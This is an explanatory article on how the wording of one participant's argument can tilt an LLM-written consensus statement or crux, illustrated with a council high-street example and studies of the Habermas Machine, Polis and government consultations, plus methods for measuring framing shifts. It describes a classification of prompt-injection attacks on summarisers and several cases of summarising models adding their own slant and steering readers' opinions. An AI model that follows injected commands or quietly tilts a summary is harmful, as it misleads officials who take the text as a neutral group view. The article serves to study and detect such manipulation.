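# Framing manipulation in AI summaries: how the wording of one argument can tilt a generated consensus statement or crux

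## How language models turn arguments into consensus statements and cruxes

Governments, councils and online platforms now use large language models to condense many people's arguments into one short text. Framing manipulation is an attempt to word an argument so that this summary favours the writer's side more than the argument's content warrants. The writer does not hack the system and need not write anything false. The summary may still read as neutral, so an official who sees only the summary has little chance of noticing the bias.

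In an invented example, a council deciding whether to close its high street to cars asks five residents what they think. Ben is for it because his children walk along the street to school and the traffic frightens him. Dev, who drives a bus, is for it provided buses can still get through. Asha runs a bakery and is against it because about a third of her customers come by car. Carol walks with a stick and is against it unless someone can still drop her at the chemist. Ewan lives one street over and can't decide because he expects the traffic to move to his street. A language model reads their five paragraphs and writes this for the councillors: "Residents want a safer and more pleasant high street. They could support a car-free trial if buses and disabled visitors keep their access and the council monitors trade and traffic nearby."

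The model here is a *summariser*, a language model that condenses several people's texts into one. It has produced a *consensus statement*, a text that should express what the group could endorse. The council might instead have asked where the five disagree. A *crux* is a claim that a disagreement depends on, and a plausible one here is "Shops on a car-free high street would lose more trade than they gain." Asha would agree with that and Ben presumably would not, and settling it would resolve much of their disagreement. Some tools now write cruxes automatically. Talk to the City, for example, generates statements meant to split participants into those who agree and those who disagree.

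*Framing* is the choice of what to emphasise, omit, presuppose and name. Ben could write that he supports "closing the high street to cars" or "giving the high street back to people". His position and reason are the same either way, but the second wording presupposes that the street once belonged to pedestrians and that somebody took it from them. If the summariser repeats the phrase, and the councillors read that residents could support a trial of giving the street back, Asha's worry about her bakery starts to look like a refusal to return something. Ben hasn't lied, and he and the other four all had to choose some wording for the plan.

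### The Habermas Machine

The best-documented summariser of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which a team led from Google DeepMind tested in experiments with 5,734 UK residents (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). The team named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The machine consists of two language models and a voting rule.

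In the high-street example, each resident first has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually a position and a reason for it. Opinions must be 10 to 200 words long, and averaged 65 in the experiments. A generative model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, drafts sixteen candidate statements from all five opinions. Then a much smaller reward model, which outputs a score instead of text, takes Asha's opinion and one candidate statement and predicts how much Asha would agree with that statement. It repeats this for every resident and candidate, and the scores produce a predicted ranking of the sixteen drafts for each resident.

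Those rankings go into a simulated election under the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time and counts how many voters rank each above the other. If the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method traces chains of victories between candidates, rates each chain by its weakest victory, and favours the candidate with the stronger chain to its rival. Near-duplicate candidates do not split the vote, so the method suits a choice among sixteen similar machine-written drafts.

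Up to this point, no resident has voted. In the experiments, the machine ran this procedure several times, and the participants ranked the winning statements themselves. Each member then wrote a private critique of the top-ranked statement. The machine drafted new statements from the opinions, the critiques and that first winner, and the group ranked the new statements. Finally, everyone chose between the first winner and the revised one. Each question took about fifteen minutes.

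To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 six-person groups (439 participants) and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and were promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. In every round, the other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the human mediator. They preferred the machine's in 56% of comparisons, a modest but real margin. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

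Other results from the same experiments matter more for manipulation. Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64 to 68% of final choices. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a nearly proportional weight of 0.29. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. Critiquing the initial statement therefore gave minorities more influence over the text, which is desirable in a fair mediator but is also something a strategic participant could use.

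Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points after deliberation, but did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. A tilted statement might therefore shift its readers' views in the direction of the tilt. However, Tessler and colleagues found no relationship between how often a group's statements leaned towards the majority and how far its members later shifted that way, though nobody in those experiments was instructed to tilt anything.

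The design uses each participant's text in two ways. The first is as a substitute for the participant's vote, with the reward model predicting Asha's ranking from what Asha wrote. Each ranking counts once, however strongly the participant writes, which is a sensible safeguard. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that an earlier version, which weighed the strength of people's preferences against each other, may have been more open to participants who overstate how much they like or dislike an option.

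The text is also the raw material for the drafts, and no rule at that stage gives each person equal weight. Five opinions of average length total about 325 words and the statement has perhaps 126, so most of what people wrote has to be cut, and the generative model determines what stays. If Ben's phrase appears in all sixteen drafts, the draft that wins the election will contain it. This is an inference from how the machine works, and nobody measured the effect in these experiments. Asha can object to the phrase in the critique round if she notices it.

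### Polis, and what changes when a model writes the report

Polis, a platform in use since 2012, relies on participants rather than a machine to write the statements. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes how participants write short comments in response to an open question and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's comments. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment. It then reduces the table to two dimensions by principal components analysis and sorts people who vote alike into groups by k-means clustering. From these groups it can identify comments that win support in every group, as well as comments that best distinguish one group from another, which serve much the same purpose as cruxes.

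On Polis, "give the high street back to people" would appear as one comment with its vote count beside it. Asha could vote against it, and somebody else could submit a plainer version. Loaded wording can still attract votes that plain wording would not, but the phrase stays in its own comment and does not become part of a text presented as everyone's view.

That protection lasts only as long as readers see the comments in their original form. A Polis conversation can gather millions of votes, and an analyst used to need dozens of hours to turn them into a report a mayor could read. Small and colleagues tested Claude, Anthropic's language model, on this task, using a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of 65,000 residents had taken part. The summaries broadly matched their own manual analysis. But in one, Claude wrote that a group "mostly disagreed with comments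 related to the opioid crisis", so readers can't tell which side the group was on. This was a 2023 model working from a small batch of comments, and a version that could read the whole conversation at once did markedly better. Still, the error occurred where a paraphrase replaced the comments. Small and colleagues warned that a model's biases could skew such summaries, and listed prompt injection (text in the input that the model follows as an instruction) as an unsolved problem.

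*Computing consensus* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, argues that Polis's developers have recast consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds. If people do achieve consensus by talking, the wording of the final report is a large part of what they are negotiating, and a summariser that chooses the words influences that negotiation. Treating consensus as a pattern makes the wording look like a detail of presentation.

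### Current uses

Summarising is already among the most common uses of AI in public participation, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), which draws on 50 cases from 22 countries. Canada's innovation ministry, for example, received more than 11,000 submissions on its AI strategy in October 2025, containing some 64,600 answers to 26 questions. It used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify common themes, and staff reviewed the results at several stages. But BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that the ministry did not publish its prompts, and that its report attributes strong views to respondents without stating how many held them.

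The ministry's models also processed 32 papers from an expert task force. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, argued that the official summary softened the experts' blunt advice into balanced language and suggested agreement that did not exist. He compared it with summaries he had ChatGPT and Perplexity write, which cannot show whether the models or the ministry caused the softening. The comparison does show how hard this is to determine even when the expert papers are public, and most readers of a consultation report will never open the originals.

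*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views, which it turns into a short opinion when it joins a deliberation. It can read everyone else's opinions, propose a consensus statement, and rank the proposed statements. The Schulze method then picks a winner from the rankings. By the time of writing, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

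On such a platform, agents often write the words that reach the aggregation stage. Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote unprompted were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649, though only 33 opinions came from interviews). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same phrase. Users can correct what an agent wrote for them, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform ever revised one. The platform also accepts agents that users run themselves, with any model and prompt. A participant could use such an agent to choose wording for its effect on the outcome, though Low and colleagues report no case of this.

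### Preference training

The chat models that do most of this summarising have gone through *preference training*, which pushes a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate more highly. Usually, raters first compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, typically so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. Pushing too hard for high scores leads to strange text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so the usual method also penalises moving away from the original model. It maximises the average of r − β·KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the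 original's, and β sets how heavily that move is penalised. The lower β is, the more the raters' preferences can change the model. Raters' preferences also shape how the Habermas Machine writes, but by a different method. Its generative model learned by imitating statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and its reward model chooses among finished drafts.

### An input that has to stay open

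Computer security often starts with deciding who may write to a system, and a council can do the same. It can check that each account belongs to a resident, allow one submission per person, and screen for text that looks like commands to the model. Ben would pass all these checks, because he is a real resident with one account who believes what he wrote and only chose to say "giving back" rather than "closing".

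The council could take the choice of words away from him by replacing the paragraphs with tick-boxes. But that would be a poll, and it would not have revealed Carol's chemist or Dev's buses, the conditions that made a joint statement possible. One compromise is to sort free-text answers into themes. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes a UK Department for Transport tool that does this, using themes that people have checked. Phrasing presumably matters less when the output is a label, but it could still have some influence because the public writes in its own words and analysts pick quotations for the report.

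Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine does no fact-checking and that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. A login can verify that Ben lives in the town but not that he is arguing in good faith, and he may be able to tilt the summary even if he is. When a process asks people to argue in their own words, anyone it admits can choose those words for their effect on the summariser, and access controls can't prevent this.

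## What counts as framing manipulation

Suppose Ben writes his paragraph twice, once with "closing the high street to cars" and once with "giving the high street back to people", and changes nothing else. The council runs its summariser on each version, along with the same texts from the other four residents. If the second summary leans further towards the closure, the wording alone moved it, though a real test needs many runs of each version because a model can write a different summary each time. The difference is a *framing shift*, and framing manipulation is the attempt to produce a shift in favour of one's own position.

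It can be hard to change the wording of an argument while keeping its claims fixed. The clearest cases are pairs of wordings that state the same fact. Asha can write that a third of her customers come by car or that two thirds of them don't, and anyone who accepts the first sentence has to accept the second. "Giving the street back" is less clear, because someone could call what it presupposes about the street's past a factual claim. A workable rule is to count whatever the writer asserts outright as a claim, and whatever the wording presupposes as framing. The test then works for emphasis, presupposition and naming, but it misses selective omission. If Asha leaves out that her trade went up when the street closed for a festival last summer, she has framed her case, but adding that fact would change her claims as well as her words.

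The second condition is that the summary must still pass as neutral to a reader who has not seen the inputs. A councillor who read "Residents demand their street back from motorists" would probably ask to see the original paragraphs. "Residents could support a trial of giving the street back, provided buses keep their access" would not raise that suspicion. Research on other attacks often uses the opposite standard. *DiscourseFlip* (2026), a study of attacks on chatbots that look up documents before answering, counts an attack as successful only if the answer is clearly biased towards the attacker's goal, and treats a neutral or hedged answer as a failure. By that standard, a balanced statement that repeats Ben's phrase would be a failed attack, though it may be the best result he could hope for.

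### What the attacker has

Ben controls one short text. He can't see or change the model, the council's instructions to it, or what his neighbours write. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis by Gudiño-Rosero (2026), separates attacks that need only a user's access from those that need more, such as poisoning a model's training data. Everything Ben does here falls in the first group.

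Ben may also be able to practise on the same model. Gudiño-Rosero generated consensus statements with seven fairly small models, each of which runs on a single data-centre graphics card or is available online through its developer. Ben could invent four plausible neighbours, try his paragraph in thirty wordings, and submit the one that works best. He would still have to guess the council's prompt and the real neighbours' opinions, and it is not known how well his chosen wording would work on the real system.

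### Other ways to tilt a summary

The test excludes three kinds of change because each alters more than the wording. First, Ben could add that a car knocked down a pupil outside the school last spring. If that is true, he has given a better reason, and the summary ought to lean further towards closure. Second, he could add the same claim when no car hit anybody, which would be a falsehood that a fact-checker could catch. Third, Dev, who supports the closure if buses can get through, could write that he opposes it outright, hoping for a stronger guarantee for buses. This would misreport his position, and a system like the Habermas Machine would also predict his vote from the false opinion.

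In a prompt injection, Ben's paragraph would contain an order to the summariser, for instance to report that everyone backs the closure. Gudiño-Rosero classifies such attacks by four features:

- whether people can read the text or only a machine can make use of it;
- whether it tells the model to ignore its task or first supplies a fake finished answer;
- whether it supports or criticises the proposal;
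- which rhetorical strategy it uses: an emotional appeal, false authority, a claim that agreement is impossible, a direct order or invented statistics.

The terms here can be confusing, because Gudiño-Rosero uses "framing" for the choice between support and criticism, and honest residents also make emotional appeals. An injection differs from framing in that it tries to replace the summariser's task. "Give the street back to people" is framing, because it would also make sense in a letter to the local newspaper, where there is no model to command. An invented poll with no command attached is a false claim.

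The summariser may also favour the closure whatever Ben writes. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning and voice. They scored the opinion in each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after editing, and found that the edits shifted it anyway. Google's gemma-3-12b-it moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. In the high-street example, a model with a similar slant would call any car-free street "safer and more pleasant". The slant is present in both runs of the test, so it cancels out of the comparison if it is constant. But if some wordings bring it out more than others, Ben can use it, and the test will show the difference.

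The operator's slant comes from the prompt or the settings. If the council tells its summariser to concentrate on how the scheme could work, the summariser will turn Asha's objection into a condition, however she words it. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a comparable case on X, where users can ask the platform's model, Grok, to explain a post. They used X's published prompt to reproduce the feature for 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts on abortion, and collected 1,170 explanatory claims. Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a post's stance if the post was pro-life. When they removed one of X's four guidelines, which told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant. They could trace the bias because X had published the prompt, which Canada's innovation ministry did not do for its AI consultation.

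### AI summarization optimization

The closest published account of framing manipulation concerns office meetings. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) predict that people will start speaking to the AI notetaker as much as to their colleagues, because its summary becomes the official record. They call this *AI summarization optimization*, after search-engine optimization, the practice of writing web pages to rank well in search results. They expect speakers to use phrases such as "key takeaway" and "action item", which match the headings many notetakers produce. They also expect speakers to keep statements short, repeat them, contrast what matters with what doesn't, and time their remarks for the start of the meeting or for points where the topic changes.

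Much of this would carry over to a written consultation. Ben could open with "The key point is a safe walk to school" and repeat it in his last sentence. Timing matters less, because the operator decides the order in which the model reads the texts and can shuffle them. Gudiño-Rosero notes that Tessler and colleagues made about twenty random orderings of each group's opinions in the Habermas Machine data, partly to reduce order effects.

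Evron and Schneier argue for a prediction but don't test it. They cite earlier findings that summarisers rely too heavily on the opening of news articles, that models give too little weight to the middle of a transcript, and that models can't reliably tell instructions inside a text from ordinary content. The last is more relevant to prompt injection than to emphasis. These findings make the techniques plausible, but they don't establish that someone who says "key takeaway" gets more space in the notes, or how much more. A year after the article appeared, nobody seems to have published a measurement of this effect.

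### Hard cases

Carol writes clearly, while Ewan takes four sentences to reach his worry about traffic moving to his street. The summary mentions Carol's trip to the chemist but omits Ewan's worry. If someone muddled Carol's paragraph without changing its claims, the summary would probably give her view less weight, so under the test her clear writing produces a framing shift. But she may have received only the weight her reasons deserved, while Ewan received too little. The test compares two wordings and can't show which led to the right summary.

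One fix is to compare each text with a plain paraphrase. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), a study of how models simulate people's opinions in online discussions, similarly rewrites a single message in several ways, including a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and tone. But someone has to write the paraphrase, and editing experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that a language model may add its own slant. Every version of Carol's argument has to be worded somehow, so none is a neutral baseline, and someone has to judge how much weight her argument warrants.

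People with minority views have a stronger reason to word their arguments to suit the AI summariser. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on US tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most people's. A scoring model trained on human ratings then estimated, from 0 to 1, how well summaries by various language models represented each opinion. Opinions from people who said they were in a minority scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. In a control with randomly selected opinions, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The differences are small, and the scoring model agrees only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48), but minority opinions scored lower with every summariser.

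The study suggests that people who feel they are in a minority write less confidently or clearly, which makes a summariser more likely to overlook them. This is an interpretation of examples, and nobody tested it by rewriting the opinions. If it is right, Asha could recover some lost weight by rewriting her paragraph in a confident, well-signposted style. Under the definition, this isn't manipulation as long as her paragraph gets no more weight than its content warrants, even if Ben used the same techniques to get more than his share.

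Asha can't easily know how far to go, though. The study also used software to find opinions that were unusual in meaning, and these overlapped by less than 10% with the opinions of people who felt they were in a minority. Someone who expects the summariser to ignore her may hold a common view that it already represents well, and the same rewriting would then give her view too much weight. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that models must respond to what users want, resist manipulation and represent minorities faithfully. These aims conflict in Asha's case, because a summariser that ignored changes of style would resist Ben's tricks but also take away her remedy.

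Suppose all five residents ask the same chatbot to polish their paragraphs. If it leans towards car-free streets, it makes Ben's text warmer and Asha's milder, and the summary tilts towards the closure although nobody planned it. The test may barely detect this, because restoring Ben's original wording leaves four polished texts in place. The council would have to restore all five to see the effect. Asha's own editing worked against her, so this is better classed as the model's own slant entering through the inputs.

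Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people on a social network use the same AI to edit their posts. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with (weight λ) and the AI-edited opinions of the people who influence them (weight 1 − λ). In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the point towards which it pulls everyone and a lower m means a stronger pull. If everyone has the same λ and the same total influence on others, the eventual shift in average opinion equals the bias from a single round of editing multiplied by

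(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, for example, the multiplier is about 1.6. In simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the shift was as much as 8.9 times the one-off bias. The opinions were simulated, and the amplification depends on people influencing one another over many rounds, so a consultation in which everybody writes once would have only the one-off bias. Adding participants would not cancel that bias if the same model edits all their texts in the same direction.

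### Whether "manipulation" is the right word

The test detects a change in a summary, but calling that change "manipulation" usually accuses someone of wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most philosophical accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Ben doesn't pressure anyone, but some of the other accounts fit him well. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Councillors who read Ben's phrase in a neutral-looking summary are in that position. For Klenk, a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons to the people he influences. Ben would fit that account if he tried thirty wordings on a practice copy and submitted the one that scored highest.

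An obvious defence is that framing is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its fatality rate, and even if she gives both, she has to put one first. The encyclopedia replies by comparing framing to riding in a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door has still done wrong. This is a good reply if Ben practised, but it has much less force if he wrote the first phrase that came to him.

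Ben's sincerity also counts in his favour. On Mills's account, a manipulator offers reasons he knows to be bad and disguises them as good ones. Ben believes the street belongs to people on foot, so he is not manipulating anyone in that sense. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, since much of it smooths ordinary social life.

Replying to Schneier in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics*, Rowe points out that whoever wrote up and circulated the minutes of a meeting always shaped what people remembered of it. Rowe considers this a normal part of how organisations work, not manipulation. But colleagues usually know who took the minutes and can complain to that person, whereas Ben's phrase reaches the councillors as the residents' shared view, without his name on it. Rowe accepts that automation makes such influence less visible, which is the objection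 raised in the hidden-influence account.

The word "manipulation" fits best when an author tunes the wording to the summariser and relies on readers not noticing, and fits badly when a sincere phrase happens to survive into the summary. The council can't tell which happened by reading the submission, because the text may be identical in both cases. Barnhill, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, suggests that applied ethics can often do without an agreed definition and ask instead which feature of an influence prompts the complaint. Here, the complaint is that councillors mistake one resident's wording for the group's, which the council can look for without deciding what Ben intended.

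## How to measure a shift in framing

To find out whether Ben's phrase tilted the summary, the council needs to score how far a summary leans for or against closing the street, say from −1 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly in favour), with 0 as neutral. People could score the summaries, but a proper test can produce hundreds, so researchers often use a language model, which they call a *judge*. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (2023) introduced a simple version of this method. It asks a model where a tweet or a sentence stands between left and right, then averages the answers to place a longer text or a politician. The council's judge would answer a narrower question about one proposal. The council should give it only the summary, without indicating which version of Ben's paragraph was used.

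### From scores to a framing shift

The council averages the lean of many summaries for each version of Ben's paragraph, with the other four texts unchanged, and subtracts:

framing shift = mean lean (reworded) − mean lean (original)

*DeFrame* (2026), a study of social bias in language models, uses the same kind of subtraction. Its "framing disparity" is a model's bias score on positively worded prompts minus its score on negatively worded ones.

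Any rewording might move a summary a little, including one that nobody meant as an attack. The council therefore needs a third version of Ben's paragraph, a harmless paraphrase that changes his words without making them more loaded. It subtracts the shift that this paraphrase causes:

excess shift = shift from the adversarial rewording − shift from the harmless paraphrase

With invented figures, the results might look like this:

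| Version of Ben's paragraph | Mean lean | Shift from the original | Three-way label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | – | Ambiguous |
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.08 | 0.03 | Ambiguous |
| Adversarial rewording | 0.31 | 0.26 | Ambiguous |

The excess shift is 0.26 − 0.03 = 0.23. The original cancels out, since 0.31 − 0.08 gives the same answer, but it is still worth running because it shows how far the harmless paraphrase moved the lean. If that shift had been 0.2, the council would know that its summariser reacts strongly to any change of wording. Several paraphrases are better than one, because a single paraphrase could have a slant that its writer didn't notice.

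The last column shows the result if the council records only valence, meaning whether a summary agrees with the proposal, disagrees or is ambiguous. If "ambiguous" covers everything from −0.33 to 0.33, all three averages get the same label and the attack appears to have had no effect. An agreement rate, which counts how often a statement keeps its valence after an attack, would miss the shift too. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) also uses categories, and counts a framing change when a source and its summary fall into different ones, such as positive and neutral. Categories can also exaggerate a shift, because a move from 0.32 to 0.34 would count as a change.

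If a chatbot wrote the harmless paraphrase from Ben's loaded paragraph, it would probably keep much of his slant and could add its own. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) used a model to produce 540 slanted versions of 60 news articles without changing the facts. The versions used more loaded words, changed who appeared as the actor in a sentence, or changed the order of information. Three other models then tried to rewrite the slanted versions with as little framing as possible. They preserved the facts fairly well, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but reversed only 4 to 7% of the slanting edits. A baseline made this way would make the excess shift look too small. It is safer to write both the paraphrase and the adversarial version from the same plain paragraph.

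### Telling a shift from chance

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample many outputs for each input and then run a permutation test to separate the effect of a change to the input from the usual variation between runs.

To apply the test to lean scores, the council would pool 50 scores from the original and 50 from the reworded version, shuffle them, deal them into two piles of 50, and record the difference between the piles' averages. It would do this 999 times. If the wording had no effect, the real difference between the original and reworded averages should look like one of the shuffled ones. If no shuffle produces a difference as large as the real one, the p-value is 1/1000.

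Rauba and colleagues themselves compare meanings rather than lean. They turn each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure whether outputs from the two different inputs are less similar than outputs from the same input. This would also detect a summary that said more about Dev's buses, and it may catch changes that don't change the lean score. But it doesn't show which side a change helps, so the two tests complement each other.

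The more the summaries vary, the more of them the council needs. Suppose the lean of individual summaries has a standard deviation of 0.3 (another invented figure). With 50 summaries per version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.06, so a difference of 0.23 is almost four standard errors and very unlikely to be luck. With only five per version, the standard error is 0.19, and the same difference could easily be luck.

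Luck is a bigger problem if Ben tries thirty wordings and keeps the best. With the same figures, even if none of the wordings had any effect, the highest-scoring one would come out about 0.09 above the average because its summaries happened to be the most favourable. Ben can correct for this by testing the winning wording again on fresh summaries.

Even then, a convincing result covers only one proposal and one set of neighbours. To generalise about a summariser, researchers need to test many proposals and groups and treat each of those, rather than each summary, as one observation, because five hundred summaries of the high-street dispute are still evidence about a single dispute.

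The closest published measurement is a medical study, *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It used 30 cancer-trial abstracts that put a positive gloss, or "spin", on results that were not statistically significant. Earlier researchers had rewritten each one without the spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length. Twenty-two language models wrote plain-language summaries of both versions of each abstract, and judge models rated from each summary how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The judges gave higher ratings to summaries of the spun versions, so the spin had carried over into the summaries.

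That is strong evidence that the slant of an input can carry over into a summary, but it isn't a clean measure of framing, because there was no harmless paraphrase to compare against and some pairs differ in content. In one pair, the version without spin also gives the death rates and adds an outcome on which the two treatments did not differ significantly. Some of the difference may come from these extra facts. A medical abstract is also summarized on its own, whereas Ben's paragraph is one of five that shape the summary.

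### What a lean score misses

Two summaries can have the same lean and still treat the sides differently. A judge could reasonably give both sentences in each row of this table the same or nearly the same score.

| What differs | One summary | Another summary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each side's claims covered | "Some want a safer walk to school, while others fear lost trade, lost access and more traffic nearby." | "Some want a safer walk to school, while others have concerns." |
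| Claim stated as fact or attributed to someone | "Shops would lose trade, but the street would be safer." | "One shopkeeper expects to lose trade, but the street would be safer." |
| Presupposition | "The council should monitor any loss of trade." | "The council should monitor the loss of trade." |
| Order | "The street would be safer, but shops could lose trade." | "Shops could lose trade, but the street would be safer." |
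| Choice of names | "Residents discussed the car-free street." | "Residents discussed the road closure." |

A study can record each of these separately. It can count how many of Asha's, Carol's and Ewan's reasons appear and how many claims have a named or described source, and note which side's reason comes first. For names, a list of loaded words can miss the slant because it ignores context. *AdvSumm* (2025) gives an example in which a word-list measure of emotional charge scored a plainly charged generated headline at zero. Most of the slant in Ben's phrase comes from "back", which no list of loaded words would include.

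Asking a model whether a text is slanted, and how, is not reliable either. Liu gave three models the slanted articles and the 60 untouched ones, and asked them to name the type of framing or report that there was none. The best, Kimi-K2.6, scored 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it reported framing in 75% of the untouched articles. All three models were best at spotting loaded words and considerably worse at noticing a changed order. Narrow questions, such as whether a summary attributes the loss of trade to anyone, may well get better answers, but somebody would need to check those answers against human readers' judgments.

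### Whether a summary contains framing

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) introduces FIFO, the largest effort to measure framing in machine-written summaries. The benchmark contains 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, written by 27 systems and each labelled "framed" or "not framed". A summary counts as framed if it presents the event through a recognisable interpretation, for example by assigning blame, choosing evaluative words or leaving something out. In one case, the human-written summary reported a study's finding that South African burgers and sausages contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat. A system wrote instead that a growing scandal had hit the country.

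Each label was the majority vote of three OpenAI models. To check the labels, an expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the summaries by hand and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. The models' labels agreed with the expert labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough to compare averages, though many individual labels will be wrong.

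Pastorino and Moosavi used the expert labels to correct the averages. When the models voted "framed", the experts agreed 77.8% of the time, and when the models voted "not framed", the experts still found framing in 16.3% of cases. Each summary therefore counts as 0.778 or 0.163 instead of 1 or 0. If the models label a share *p* of a system's summaries as framed, its corrected rate is

0.163 + 0.615*p*

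so a ten-point gap between two systems shrinks to about six. The correction assumes that the models make mistakes at the same rate for every system and topic. With 320 expert labels spread over 27 systems, there are only about 12 per system, which is too few to check this.

Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often had higher framing rates than human writers. People framed about 53% of their summaries of political news, and nearly all the larger models exceeded that. In health and science the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Models trained further on the dataset's human-written summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. Some small models also had low rates, but partly because they wrote poor summaries that left little room for interpretation. Most of these systems are now old, so the method matters more than the ranking.

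FIFO doesn't measure a framing shift, because each system summarised only one version of each article. If a summary is framed, the framing could have come from the journalist, the summariser or both. To find out which, someone would have to reword the article and run the system again. FIFO's "framed" label also doesn't show which side the framing favours, so if Ben's rewording turned a summary framed against the closure into one framed in favour of it, both would get the same label.

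The label is more useful for testing the definition's other condition, that a manipulated summary must still pass as neutral. The council could run a FIFO-style detector on the summaries from Ben's reworded paragraph to see how many look slanted on their own. But an expert in framing will notice wording that a councillor wouldn't, so ratings from ordinary readers would test this condition more directly.

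### Which arguments survive

For the share of each side's claims that a summary covers, there is careful work on which automatic scores to trust. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, studied summaries of what the political left or right thinks about a topic. Annotators highlighted the main points in 50 documents, and a language model rewrote each highlighted passage as a short key point. Ri and colleagues then built summaries from these key points and mixed in wrong ones, which they took from the other side or made by reversing a real one. This gave them 370 pairs of article and summary for which they knew the right scores in advance:

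coverage = correct key points in the summary ÷ all key points in the source

faithfulness = correct key points in the summary ÷ all key points in the summary

If a source has five key points and the summary contains three of them plus one wrong point, coverage is 0.6 and faithfulness is 0.75.

Each automatic score was tested on how well it correlated with the true score and how often it was higher for the better of two summaries of the same source. For coverage, a language model judge that gave ratings from 1 to 5 had the highest correlation, at 0.71. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, reached 0.53, and ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, reached 0.47. For faithfulness, a judge model also had the highest correlation (0.71), followed by AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency (0.65).

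The results for picking the better summary were different. On faithfulness, the judge was right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while AlignScore was right 77% of the time. On coverage, BERTScore was right 82% of the time and the judge 74%. These percentages are more relevant to Ben's case, which calls for comparing summaries of nearly identical inputs. A council that chose its measures by correlation alone could choose badly. The judge was a small model, Mistral 7B, and a stronger one might do better.

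Ri and colleagues also used such scores to improve the summaries. Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine versions of each, and a second model chose the one with the best predicted coverage and faithfulness. According to human annotators, this *reranking* raised coverage from 0.35 to 0.41 and faithfulness from 0.64 to 0.67. Preference training on the reranked summaries raised both further, to 0.44 and 0.72. Having the model revise its own drafts or several models debate helped much less.

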